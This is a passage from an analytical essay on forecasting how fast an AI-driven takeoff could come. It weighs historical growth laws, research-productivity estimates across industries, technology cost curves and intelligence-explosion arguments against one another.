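A correlation between population and its growth rate could have other causes, so Kremer looked for a case where the two theories' predictions differ. Around 10,000 BC, the ice sheets melted and rising seas flooded the land bridges between the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. If technology improved independently of population, a region's size should not have affected how advanced its technology was by 1500, when contact resumed. If people were the source of ideas, the larger regions, which started with more people, should have developed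 more advanced technology.

| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² about 1500 | Kremer's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (set to match) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

The regions ranked in the same order by technology as by land area. The Americas had cities, agriculture and elaborate calendars, while mainland Australia had hunter-gatherers with boomerangs and polished stone tools. Tasmania lacked both tools and had lost the ability to make bone tools. Kremer puts the probability of this order arising by chance at 1 in 24. It falls to 1 in 120 with the addition of tiny Flinders Island, whose last inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them.

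This comparison of landmasses is the best evidence in the long record that the link from people to ideas is causal, but it ranks only four or five places. A larger landmass also has more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, and the test can't separate that advantage from the advantage of having more inventors. The model fits the order of the population densities better than their sizes. It gives the Americas about a sixth of their actual density, and matching the Old World takes a growth constant more than six times the one estimated from world population data. Kremer attributes part of the difference between the two constants to the spread of technology between regions. A forecaster can conclude from the test that more researchers produce more progress, but can't use it to estimate an exponent for that relationship.

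### Three exponential phases instead of one curve

Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised repeatedly through 2000) describes much the same history as a series of separate regimes. It models world output since two million BC as a combination of three exponential modes: hunting, farming and industry. Each mode grows at a constant rate, and overall growth speeds up when a faster mode, previously too small to notice, overtakes the old one.

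In his fit, output doubled about every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and industry tends towards a doubling time of 6.3 years. Each new mode grew about 150 to 250 times faster than the one before. If the next mode sped up growth by the same ratios, the economy would double every 9 to 16 days. The blog post *Phase Shifts* reports a similar doubling time of a week or two, with the transition starting within 70 years.

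The extrapolation rests on only two ratios, and it changed a great deal as Hanson revised the data. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, from June 1998, Hanson (1998) estimated that the next doubling time would be between one month and four years. His estimate fell to weeks by May 2000 and to days by the end of that year. World output has also not reached the industrial doubling time of 6.3 years, since its last doubling took 19 years, from 2000 to 2019. Applying the same two ratios to 19 years gives a next doubling time of four to seven weeks.

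The phase reading matters for takeoff mainly because of the kind of warning it implies, and less because of its dates. If growth follows one smooth curve, each doubling of the economy should come somewhat sooner than the last, and forecasters can observe this acceleration. If growth comes in phases, decades of steady growth are no evidence that the next phase is far off. Forecasters would instead look for a small part of the economy that is already growing much faster than the rest.

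### A fit that allows for luck

Wars, plagues and lucky inventions push growth away from a smooth path, and their effects accumulate. Roodman, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, included such shocks in a model where the growth rate of world output y is roughly s y^B, plus a constant for depreciation and a random shock at every instant. B is p − 1 in the notation of the previous section, so growth is hyperbolic on average whenever B is above zero. His preferred estimate of B, from output since 10,000 BC, is 0.55 with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46 per cent.

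AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* found a similar exponent, between 0.5 and 0.75. Roodman also applied his method to population, and got about half of Kremer's exponent from much the same data. The way a forecaster models the noise can therefore matter as much as the data. When growth is near 1 per cent a year, halving the exponent from 1 to 0.5 moves the date at which the model reaches infinity from 100 years away to 200.

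Starting from output in 2019, half of Roodman's simulated futures blow up by 2047. His plain-language account, *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), gives that median a 95 per cent range of 16 years either way. The range covers errors in estimating the median if the model is right. It leaves out the possibility that the model is wrong, and the choice of data alone moves the date considerably:

| Data | B | Median blow-up |
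|---|---|---|
| Output since 10,000 BC, one figure per decade after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 |
| Output since one million BC, one figure per decade after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| Output since one million BC, annual figures after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
| Preferred series, stopping in 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 |
| Brad De Long's output series, stopping in 2000 | 0.52 | 2022 |
| World population since 10,000 BC | about 0.5 | 2175 |

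De Long's date has already passed. The preferred series is more informative, because adding the 19 years from 2000 to 2019 delayed its blow-up date by 16 years. The date receded almost as fast as time passed, which is a sign that growth has stopped following the law.

A rough calculation that leaves out the shocks gives the same diagnosis. With B at 0.55, output would already have to be growing by about 6.5 per cent a year for the blow-up to come 28 years after 2019. Its average growth since 2000 was about 3.7 per cent a year. Starting from that rate, the same exponent puts the blow-up about 50 years after 2019.

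Roodman tested for such departures. He fitted the model only to data before each date and checked where the next observation fell among the simulated paths. World output in 1820 exceeded about 95 per cent of them, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile. The observations since 1990 have all been low. Growth during the Industrial Revolution was faster than the earlier pattern implied, and recent growth has been slower.

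Among twenty of Roodman's simulated histories starting in 10,000 BC, one blows up by 3000 BC and others have not done so by AD 5000. This spread counts against the idea that growth was always going to explode around our own century. The Slate Star Codex essay *1960: The Year The Singularity Was Cancelled* claims that an ancient Egyptian economist with modern methods would have predicted infinite growth around the early 21st century.

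Roodman takes the result to mean that the human economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest, and that the instability could push output up or down. He does not expect output to become infinite. In a version of the model with several inputs, he added a natural resource that economic activity depletes, and output shot up and then collapsed to zero.

### Whether the early data can decide

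Fits of this kind rely on the early figures having some basis in evidence. Garfinkel (2020) examined their sources in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*. As far as he could tell, Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC come from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Roodman found that researchers had largely copied and adjusted one another's figures, so agreement between published series is weak evidence that they are accurate.

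The population estimates in Kremer's own paper show how much this matters. His main series has 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500, so growth rises from about 0.04 per cent a year before AD 1 to 0.06 per cent after it. His appendix also includes plausible alternative estimates by John Durand, with midpoints of 300 million for AD 1 and 510 million for 1500. Replacing Kremer's figures for those two dates with Durand's makes growth slow slightly, from 0.043 per cent a year before AD 1 to 0.035 per cent after it.

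Garfinkel concluded that growth clearly sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but he found almost no evidence that this continued an older hyperbolic trend. A one-off transition fits at least as well. The archaeological data he considered best grounded were weak evidence against the hyperbolic trend. Of the alternatives, he thought it most likely that growth in each earlier era was irregular and stayed below some rough ceiling.

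In the discussion of Garfinkel's post, Paul Christiano accepted that the population estimates for AD 1 to 1500 are probably too noisy to use, but said this removed only one piece of the evidence for acceleration. He argued that a model with three exponential phases has more parameters than a single curve, so it should fit better even if it is wrong. He added that it fits badly after 1500, the period with the best data, when growth kept rising for centuries. Another commenter preferred the phases because there are concrete explanations of what caused each shift. Christiano replied that the Industrial Revolution has far too many such explanations.

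Roodman replied to Garfinkel that much of the critique tests whether B equals 1, as in Kremer's equation, when any B above zero leads to a blow-up. He was open to the idea that growth had accelerated in episodes, but pointed out that episodes can also lead to a blow-up. If Hanson's next phase doubles output in days, the phase after that could arrive within days and double output in seconds.

The early data can't show which shape is right. Even if the criticism is correct, growth was far faster in 1950 than in 1500, and almost certainly faster in 1500 than in the Stone Age. This is enough to reject the assumption that growth rates never change much, but not to estimate an exponent to one decimal place or predict a date.

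### The doomsday equation

A forecast from 1960 shows how such a law fails. Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot reasoned that people, unlike bacteria in a dish, help one another to survive by sharing what they learn, so a larger population should grow faster. They fitted two thousand years of population estimates with

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year. The denominator reaches zero on Friday 13 November 2026, when population becomes infinite. They presumably chose a Friday the 13th as a joke, but the fit was serious. Its growth rate is almost exactly proportional to population, as in the equation that Kremer later derived.

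The table compares the formula with Kremer's figures up to 1990 and United Nations estimates after that. Growth is the yearly average over the following decade.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Growth, formula | Growth, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 1.4% | 1.8% |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 2.4% | 1.8% |
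| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 3.1% | 1.5% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 4.6% | 1.3% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 8.9% | 1.2% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | | |

The formula gives a population of 205 billion at the start of 2026. The actual population in October 2026, a few weeks before the predicted Friday, is about 8.3 billion.

For thirty years after the formula was published, the world had more people than it predicted. The total was still slightly above the prediction in 1990 and fell below it only later that decade. But population growth had peaked at 2.1 per cent in 1968, and from the 1970s on it fell further and further behind the rate the formula required. When a quantity has grown for a long time, its level reflects all that past growth, so the failure of a feedback law shows up in the growth rate decades before it shows up in the level. Any claim that an AI capability curve is hyperbolic can be checked the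 same way, by comparing the curve's growth rate with the rate the claim requires.

The link from output to population broke. World output kept growing, but families stopped having more children as their incomes rose. Women had on average 4.97 children in the early 1950s and 2.47 in the late 2010s, according to the United Nations figures that Roodman cites. One leading explanation is that technology raised the value of education, so parents had fewer children and invested more in each. In the terms of the previous section, the elasticity of population to output had been positive for thousands of years and then fell below zero in much of the world. Fitting a curve to the totals before 1960 would not have revealed this, because the formula contains no births, incomes or schools. A forecaster who had followed each link separately could have seen that fertility was already falling in the richest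 countries.

### Steady growth through a century of automation

Output per person has not kept accelerating in the countries at the technological frontier, as it might have if people had remained the only constraint on growth. Roodman puts average growth in American output per person at 1.7 per cent a year since 1820, a period that includes steam power, electrification and computers.

Productivity may not even have kept up steady percentage growth. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, found that it rises by roughly constant amounts, so its percentage growth slowly falls. He dates increases in the yearly increment to around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, report that professional forecasts of productivity follow the same additive pattern. In the simple power law, constant increments mean p = 0, compared with about 1.55 for Roodman's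 world output and 2 for Kremer's population. The best-measured data therefore give the lowest exponent, but they come from a period when higher output had already stopped leading to more people, so part of the feedback loop was missing.

In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) attributes the long acceleration of growth to population rising with output, and the last 150 years of steady growth to the loss of that link. Once population no longer responds to output, a steadily growing workforce can sustain exponential growth but can't speed it up. Roodman thinks this leaves something unexplained, because American population growth fell from 2.9 per cent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 per cent in the 2010s without a matching fall in the growth of output per head.

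Aghion, Jones and Jones offered another explanation in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). In their model, production depends on many tasks that substitute poorly for one another, so the tasks that are hardest to improve limit total output. As machines make some goods cheap, spending shifts to whatever still needs people. As an extreme example with invented numbers, suppose output needs every task in fixed proportions, machines do the automated tasks at almost no cost, and people divide their time among the others. Output is then inversely proportional to the share of tasks that people still do. If machines take over 2 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, output grows by about 2 per cent a year, without accelerating, for as long as this continues.

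The weak-link argument is a good reason to distrust forecasts that infer explosive growth from extensive automation alone, but it does not imply that growth will stay at 2 per cent. In the same example, growth rises to about 10 per cent a year if machines take over 10 per cent of the remaining tasks each year. Once machines can do every task, human labour no longer limits output.

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, first circulated in 2015, Nordhaus looked for signs that should precede explosive growth. He reasoned that computers could cause such growth only if they substituted easily enough for labour and other conventional inputs. In that case, productivity growth should be accelerating and capital's share of income should be rising towards 100%. Capital's share had risen, but productivity growth had not accelerated, and he concluded that the Singularity was not near. His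 data predate the AI systems that now do research work, but the tests are still worth repeating because they set out in advance which signs to look for.

National output figures may give little warning of a takeoff. In the exchange with Garfinkel's readers, Christiano imagined an automated part of the economy that doubles every one to two years. At a tenth of the economy, it would add about 5 percentage points to annual growth. At a hundredth, it would add about half a point, which is easy to mistake for an ordinary good year. Growing from a hundredth to a tenth takes a little over three doublings, or roughly three to seven years. The sector's growth would be obvious throughout that time, while national totals would still look normal.

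### Buying labour with output

People who expect AI to restart the old acceleration argue that it could again let higher output produce more of the labour that generates ideas. Parents no longer respond to higher output by having more children, but a company can spend extra revenue on chips and run more AI workers. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* concludes that models with diminishing returns to research are consistent with the record both before and after 1880. They give no acceleration since 1880, when population did not respond to output in this way, and they allow growth faster than exponential if the response returns.

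This reply makes the steady growth of the past century much weaker evidence against a takeoff, because the feedback loop was not closed during that century. But it does not answer the weak-link argument that AI workers restore the loop fully only if they can do every task that holds back further progress. If they cannot, the remaining human tasks or a compute bottleneck would limit growth however cheap AI labour became.

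Even if AI replaced human workers completely, the old growth law would not return with the same constants. Land limited how many people a given technology could feed, while chips and electricity limit how many AI workers a given budget can run. The generation time would also change, because a child takes about twenty years to become a worker, whereas a trained AI model can start work as soon as a chip is free to run it. Kremer's and Roodman's fitted constants reflect that twenty-year delay, so extrapolating from them is of very little use for predicting whether an AI loop would take months or decades. To estimate that, a forecaster needs to know how much AI labour an extra unit of revenue buys, how long it takes to put that labour to work, and how much research it then adds.

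## Using research productivity in other industries

How much progress an extra unit of research adds is easiest to measure in industries that keep records of both their results and their research spending. The main source is Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a working paper by four economists that the *American Economic Review* published in revised form in 2020. They followed one ratio over time in computer chips, crops, medicine, individual companies and the whole US economy:

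research productivity = (growth rate of the output) / (effective number of researchers)

This ratio would stay level if a fixed number of researchers could sustain steady percentage growth. A falling ratio means that ideas are getting harder to find, at least in the sense that each percentage point of growth takes more researchers.

The number of "effective" researchers is research spending divided by the average wage of university graduates. If a laboratory's budget quadruples while that wage doubles, it has twice as many effective researchers. The measure converts spending on equipment into the number of people that money could have hired, and gives less weight to less talented researchers because they earn less.

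In Jones's law with λ = 1, research productivity falls by β per cent whenever the technology improves by 1 per cent. Dividing the yearly percentage fall in research productivity by the technology's yearly percentage growth therefore gives β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and r is 1/β.

| Output | Period | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity | β | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
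| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold | 0.2 | 5 |
| Sales of US companies | three decades | 3.8-fold | 9.2-fold | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Cotton yield | 1969–2009 | 11-fold | 3.8-fold | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| US total factor productivity | 1930–2015 | 23-fold | 41-fold | 3.4 | 0.3 |
| Soybean yield | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 19-fold | 6.3 | 0.16 |
| Wheat yield | 1969–2009 | 6-fold | 12-fold | 6.8 | 0.15 |
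| Corn yield | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold | 7.2 | 0.14 |

Total factor productivity is the part of output that labour and capital do not explain. Its growth slowed somewhat, but most of the 41-fold fall in research productivity comes from the 23-fold rise in research effort. At that rate of decline, the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth steady.

The crop rows include only research on better seeds. Adding research on pesticides and herbicides lowers β to between 3.7 and 4.5 for corn, soybeans and wheat. For cotton, research productivity then rises by 1.3 per cent a year instead of falling, the only increase among the crop, chip and economy-wide estimates.

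The table has no row for medical research because its results do not grow exponentially. Life expectancy rises by a roughly constant number of years per decade, so Bloom and colleagues measured years of life saved and used publications and clinical trials as the research input. In the mid-1980s, each published breast cancer trial was associated with about 16 years of life saved per 100,000 people. By 2006, the figure was below one. Drug companies' research effort rose ninefold between 1970 and 2014, while the number of new drugs approved each year showed little trend.

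### From transistor counts to an exponent

The semiconductor estimate needs only two raw figures. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, which is continuous growth of ln 2 / 2, or about 35 per cent a year. Effective research rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, which is ln 18 / 43, or about 6.7 per cent a year. With λ = 1,

β = 6.7 / 35 ≈ 0.19, and r = 1 / 0.19 ≈ 5.2

Counting doublings gives the same answer. In 43 years the transistor count doubled 21.5 times and research effort doubled about 4.2 times, so the transistor count doubled a little over five times for each doubling of effort. This calculation assumes that both grew steadily, and Bloom and colleagues assumed a constant 35 per cent a year for the transistor count. If progress slowed in the later years, r was lower by then.

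The same steps work for any field with two growth rates. Cunningham and colleagues propose applying them to AI companies by dividing growth in algorithmic efficiency by growth in research effort.

### Why falling research productivity does not rule out acceleration

Research productivity fell faster in semiconductors (6.8 per cent a year) than in the US economy as a whole (5.3 per cent), although semiconductors have by far the lowest drag in the table. The yearly fall is β multiplied by the growth rate of the output, so it can be steep either because each advance makes further ideas much harder to find or because the field is advancing quickly and using up its easier ideas sooner. Steep falls alone therefore don't show that automated AI research would soon slow down, though people often cite them as evidence that it would.

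Suppose a field has λ = 1 and β = 0.8, so r is 1.25, and AI supplies all its research effort in proportion to the level of technology. Each doubling of the technology cuts research productivity by 43 per cent but doubles research effort, so growth becomes about 15 per cent faster. After five doublings, research productivity has fallen 16-fold, effort has risen 32-fold and the technology is growing twice as fast as at the start. After ten, research productivity has fallen 256-fold and growth is four times as fast as at the start. On a log-scale chart against calendar time, research productivity would decline ever more steeply because progress was accelerating.

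With the economy-wide β of 3.4, the same feedback loop weakens. One doubling of the technology cuts research productivity to about a tenth, so even with twice the research effort, growth falls to about a fifth of its earlier rate. Forecasters therefore need to know whether AI adds research effort faster than ideas get harder to find, which they can't determine from falling research productivity alone.

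The closed loop's exponent is 1 + λ − β, and the threshold is 1. With λ = 1, the exponent is 1.8 using the drag (β) measured in semiconductors and −1.4 using the drag measured in the whole economy. Without the research that AI adds, the exponent is 1 − β, which Cunningham and colleagues estimate to be below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

Chip progress did not accelerate, despite returns to research of about 5, because better chips did not do the research themselves. Companies had to hire people, and research effort rose by only about 0.19 per cent for each 1 per cent improvement in chips. Even if better chips caused that entire rise, for instance by bringing in more revenue, the loop gain was 5.2 × 0.19, or about 1, which is what steady exponential growth requires. Bloom and colleagues suggest that companies kept paying for the extra research because so many other industries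 wanted better chips.

### Disputes over what to count

Estimates of r for chips are all well above 1, but they vary with whose research counts as semiconductor research. Some chip firms made many other products, so Bloom and colleagues used patents in several ways to estimate how much of each firm's research concerned chips. Research effort rose 8-fold on the narrowest industry-wide measure, which gives an r of about 7, and 26-fold on the broadest, which gives about 4.6. Counting Intel alone gives a 347-fold rise and an r of about 2.5, but Intel did only 0.4 per cent of the industry's research in 1971, so that figure mostly reflects Intel's own growth.

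Research missing from the data could matter more. If the early records omit firms that later disappeared, research effort rose less than it seems and the estimate of r is too low. If chipmakers relied increasingly on materials science discoveries funded by others, the estimate is too high, because the calculation credits the whole improvement to the chipmakers' own research. Estimates for the US economy have a similar problem, since American companies also use ideas from abroad. Nintil cites a follow-up by Böeing and Hünermund (2020) that found the same pattern outside the United States.

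Wages tend to rise with technology, so dividing by consumer prices instead of wages would make research productivity appear to fall even if every researcher achieved as much as before. Graduates' wages are an imperfect measure, since the average graduate may have become less talented as more people went to university, but Bloom and colleagues got similar results using GDP per person instead.

### Whether growth rates are the right scale

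Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions why constant percentage growth per researcher should be the benchmark. In a simplified example from the OECD, constant research effort adds the same absolute amount to crop yields every year, so the growth rate falls from 1.5 to 1.0 per cent. Ideas have become harder to find by Bloom and colleagues' definition, but research productivity has not declined if it is measured by the absolute gain in yield.

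Bloom and colleagues measured growth rates because many economic models assume that constant research effort sustains constant percentage growth. They concede that a more accurate title might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" In Jones's law, constant absolute gains from constant effort mean β = 1. With λ = 1, that is exactly the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, so a forecaster who prefers to measure absolute gains still has to account for percentage gains getting harder. For crops, research productivity fell steeply even in absolute terms. Yields roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, in steps of fairly constant size, while the effort spent on corn and soybean seeds rose more than twentyfold, so each researcher added far fewer bushels.

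β also depends on the unit used to measure progress. If the usefulness of a chip rises only with the square root of its transistor count, usefulness grows at about 17 per cent a year instead of 35, β doubles to 0.39 and r halves to 2.6. Part of the gap in β between semiconductors and the whole economy may come from comparing a count of components with a measure of economic value. Progress in a feedback loop should be measured by the quantity that determines how much research effort goes into the next round. Algorithmic efficiency is a fairly good measure of this when AI does the research.

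### Duplicated effort

If twice as many researchers make less than twice as many discoveries, some of the apparent fall in research productivity is due to duplicated work, and ideas are getting harder to find more slowly than the table implies. Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1 in their main results, which assumes no such duplication, partly because their wage-based measure of research effort already adjusts for weaker researchers. They found that productivity still falls when λ is 0.75.

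When growth is steady, r is the ratio of the two growth rates, so it does not depend on λ. In semiconductors, r is about 5.2 whether λ is 1 and β is 0.19, or λ is 0.5 and β is about 0.10. But λ does affect the speed of a closed loop. Each doubling of the technology would make growth 75 per cent faster in the first case and 32 per cent faster in the second.

Duplication could also be worse when effort rises suddenly. Bloom and colleagues accept that duplication could reduce the gains from doubling research in a single year, and suggest that the effect might be milder if the increase were gradual. Automation might add as much research effort in a year as the chip industry added in decades. If the drag stayed at 0.19 but λ fell to 0.4 during such a surge, r would be about 2.1 instead of 5.2.

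### New fields and the value of ideas

Steam engines improved until there was little left to gain, but by then people had invented electric motors. If growth comes mainly from opening up new fields, research productivity could fall in every existing field and stay constant overall. The economy-wide row tests this possibility because it includes whatever new fields contributed, and research productivity fell 41-fold there as well. The additional researchers might still all have worked on improving existing products, while a constant number kept inventing new ones at the same rate. Bloom and colleagues think this is unlikely because it is hard to see why a growing economy would never put more people on the more productive task.

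Research can also get easier in the early years of a new field. For example, years of life saved per cancer trial rose from 1975 until the mid-1980s, then fell. A drag measured in a mature industry may therefore be too high for a young one, and a drag measured in a young industry may later increase.

Another objection accepts that growth per researcher has fallen but disputes that this is because ideas are harder to find. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) found in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* that US firms' patents per unit of research input have increased. Patents are about as strongly associated with productivity growth as before, but the growth that patents don't account for has declined. Asterisk suggests that ideas might be harder to sell. Bloom and colleagues themselves mention that established companies may spend more on defending their market position, and they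 say in a VoxEU summary that the trend is harder to explain than to show.

A patent count is a weak measure of ideas, because firms can patent smaller inventions. Still, there is good reason to distrust the company and economy-wide values of β, because they include everything that happens between an invention and a sale. This is much less of a problem for transistor counts and crop yields, which measure the technology directly.

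### A range for the drag and what it leaves out

With λ set to 1, the estimates of β run from 0.2 for semiconductors to about 7 for corn seeds. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* derives an r of about 0.32 for the US economy from Bloom and colleagues' published version, and a median of about 0.25 from its own replication, which correspond to β values of 3 to 4. For AI, a forecaster could reasonably start with a range from 0.2 to about 4, leaving out the higher crop values because they come from outputs that took half a century to double, whereas algorithmic efficiency has grown by a large factor every year. This range includes values on both sides of the threshold of 1, and narrowing it requires data from software itself, such as chess engines and language models. The industrial record is more useful for ruling out a β of zero, since nearly every case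 that Bloom and colleagues measured goes against a forecast in which a fixed amount of research effort sustains exponential progress indefinitely.

None of these industries could copy its researchers. Their research effort mostly grew by 4 to 8 per cent a year, as people finished their training and companies hired them. An AI company could run thousands of copies of its best system as soon as it had the chips. It could expand this way without hiring less talented people, but identical copies might try the same ideas, and nothing in the record shows which effect would be larger. The added effort would also be hard to measure. Cunningham and colleagues note that no existing price index suits AI research, because compute gets cheaper quickly while wages do not.

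In the industrial estimates, the number of effective researchers is a measure of total spending, which includes laboratories, test fields and machines. A 10 per cent rise in effort normally brought more of these as well as more researchers. If AI multiplies the researchers while the compute for experiments stays fixed, total research effort rises by less than the number of researchers does. Epoch AI gives this as a reason why a model in which AI labour alone drives progress would overstate the case for self-sustaining acceleration in software.

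## Using technology cost curves and the record of sudden jumps

Research spending is hard to reconstruct for most technologies, but prices often go back decades. Forecasters have long used two rules that need only records of price and production. Under Wright's law, which the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright proposed in 1936, unit cost falls by a fixed share each time cumulative production doubles:

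c = c₁ x^(−w)

Here c is the cost of one unit, c₁ is the cost of the first, x is the number ever made and w is the learning exponent. If each doubling cuts cost by 20 per cent (a "learning rate" of 20 per cent), then 2^(−w) is 0.8 and w is about 0.32. Moore's law began as Gordon Moore's forecast for the number of transistors on a chip. In its general form, a technology's cost falls by a fixed share each year:

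c = c₀ e^(−mt)

where c₀ is the starting cost, t is time in years and m is the yearly rate of decline.

If progress comes from production experience, as in Wright's law, AI that greatly increased production would also speed up improvement. It would have no such effect if progress depended only on the passage of time.

### Two laws that fit the same data

Devendra Sahal pointed out that Moore's law and Wright's law become indistinguishable when production grows exponentially. If cost falls at a steady rate m and cumulative production grows at a steady rate g, the exponent in Wright's law is w = m/g. For example, if a product's cost falls at 10 per cent a year while cumulative production grows at 31 per cent, both laws fit perfectly, with w at 0.32. If growth in cumulative production then doubled to 62 per cent, cost would fall at 20 per cent a year under Wright's law but still at 10 per cent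 under Moore's.

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested both laws on 62 technologies, from transistors to aluminium and beer, with 10 to 39 years of annual data for each. They used hindcasting, making each forecast only from data before some past date, as Roodman did for world output. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. Forecast errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between laws. In almost every case, cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially, and the measured w was close to m/g, as Sahal's argument implies.

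*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law. When one law's forecast was far off, the other's was usually off in the same direction by a similar amount.

Nagy and colleagues tested a formula by Nordhaus that has separate terms for time and production, which might show how much each contributes to falling costs. It fitted past data well but forecast badly. Production had risen steadily over time, so the two effects could not be separated in the data. The steadiness of Moore's law is therefore poor evidence that progress would keep its old pace once AI multiplied the effort behind it.

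### How quickly forecast errors grow

Even without a change of regime, trends drift. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk, in which each year brings the average trend plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. A forecaster who has m past yearly changes and looks τ years ahead should then expect a squared error of roughly

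K² (τ + τ²/m)

where K is the typical size of a yearly shock. The τ term comes from future shocks, and the τ²/m term comes from misjudging the trend. The error in the trend becomes the larger part once τ exceeds m, which is when the forecast reaches further ahead than the data reach back.

A test of the formula for forecast errors used 6,391 hindcasts of up to 20 years across 53 technologies, each based on only six years of data. Errors grew with the forecast horizon about as predicted, but the squared errors were roughly twice as large as the formula implied. Years of fast progress tended to follow each other, and the predictions matched the observed errors once the formula allowed for that correlation. There was some evidence that progress more than eleven years out was slower than forecast, though few of the records were long enough to test this.

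Technologies that improved faster were also harder to predict. Suppose some measure of AI doubles every year and a forecaster has ten years of data. The central forecast for the next five years is a 32-fold rise. With the noise typical of such a fast technology in Farmer and Lafond's sample, the range within one standard deviation is about 5-fold to 220-fold. If the measure were as steady as transistor prices, the range would be about 14-fold to 75-fold. Neither case involves a feedback loop, so a few years well above trend are weak evidence that one has started.

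The sample also favours technologies that kept improving. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose full record showed no significant improvement, including crude oil and nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. Nobody could have made that selection in advance, so their results are little help in estimating the chance that a promising trend will stall. They also cite long-run studies of computing that found faster-than-exponential improvement, and suggest that Moore's law may hold only over spans of 50 years or less.

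### When lower prices raise demand

Neither law is a complete feedback loop, because neither explains how much people produce. Lower cost can close the loop by increasing sales. Suppose that price follows cost and that each 1 per cent fall in price raises yearly sales by η per cent, so that η is the elasticity of demand. Yearly production is the rate at which cumulative production grows, which gives

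dx/dt = k x^(wη)

This is the simple power law again, with p = wη. Cumulative production grows faster than exponentially only if wη exceeds 1. The table illustrates how strongly demand would have to respond for that to happen.

| Learning rate | w | η needed for faster-than-exponential growth |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.15 | above 6.6 |
| 20% | 0.32 | above 3.1 |
| 30% | 0.51 | above 1.9 |
| 50% | 1.00 | above 1.0 |

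With a 20 per cent learning rate and a price elasticity of demand (η) of 2, each doubling of cumulative production takes 28 per cent longer than the last. With an η of 4, each takes 18 per cent less time. Doublings speed up only if η is above 3.1, which means that total spending on the product rises by more than 2 per cent for every 1 per cent fall in price. A new product may achieve this while it takes customers from older ones, but buyers' budgets eventually limit how much they can spend on it. This feedback loop would therefore probably produce a growth spurt and then slow down.

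A loop below the threshold still amplifies outside growth. Suppose rising incomes would increase sales by 10 per cent a year at constant prices. With a 20 per cent learning rate and an η of 2, sales growth settles at 10/(1 − 0.64), or about 28 per cent a year, and cost falls by about 9 per cent a year. Records from this industry would show smooth exponential curves like those Nagy and colleagues found, even though the loop could not sustain the growth by itself.

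Here w corresponds to the returns to research in the earlier growth law, and wη to the loop gain. If a fixed stock of compute runs twice as many AI researchers whenever algorithmic efficiency doubles, η is 1, so self-sustaining acceleration would need a learning rate above 50 per cent. Factory learning rates are a doubtful guide to whether AI can reach that. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out that Wright studied better manufacturing of a fixed design. Much of AI progress comes from new designs, and answering twice as many users' questions does not by itself improve the next model.

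### Chip designers who run on their own chips

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky describes asking the futurist Ray Kurzweil about a chart that extended Moore's law unchanged past the point where a $1,000 computer was a billion times as powerful as a human brain. Kurzweil replied that superintelligent machines would keep the trend going. Yudkowsky thought the machines should make the trend steeper, since the pace of chip progress depends on engineers rather than on calendar time.

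Human engineers who double computing speed every 18 months would progress faster if they themselves ran on the chips. If they sped up only after each full doubling, as in Solomonoff's model, each doubling would take half as long as the last, and computing speed would reach infinity after 36 months. If every small improvement sped them up immediately, computing speed s would follow ds/dt = k s² and reach infinity after about 26 months.

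Yudkowsky does not trust this as a quantitative estimate. He concludes only that chips should improve much faster than before, unless they happened to become much harder to design just as AI took over the work. Diminishing returns alone would not hold progress to the old pace. Including the drag implied by falling research productivity in semiconductors lowers the exponent from 2 to about 1.8 and delays the blow-up from 26 months to about 32.

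The need for physical work is a better objection, which Yudkowsky raises himself. Thinking faster does not speed up building a chip factory, raising capital for it or running the experiments that a new process requires. Suppose half of the original 18 months is thinking and the other half is building and testing. Even if thinking speed doubles with every generation of chips, no generation can take less than nine months, so progress cannot speed up without limit. Ten doublings then take 9 years instead of 15.

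How much equipment limits research depends on the field. Yudkowsky observes that most laboratories close at night, so their researchers' thinking must limit progress more than their instruments do. But in astronomy and particle physics, researchers schedule every minute of equipment time, and faster thinkers would mostly spend longer waiting for it. If an AI company's chips already run experiments round the clock, its research is closer to astronomy in this respect.

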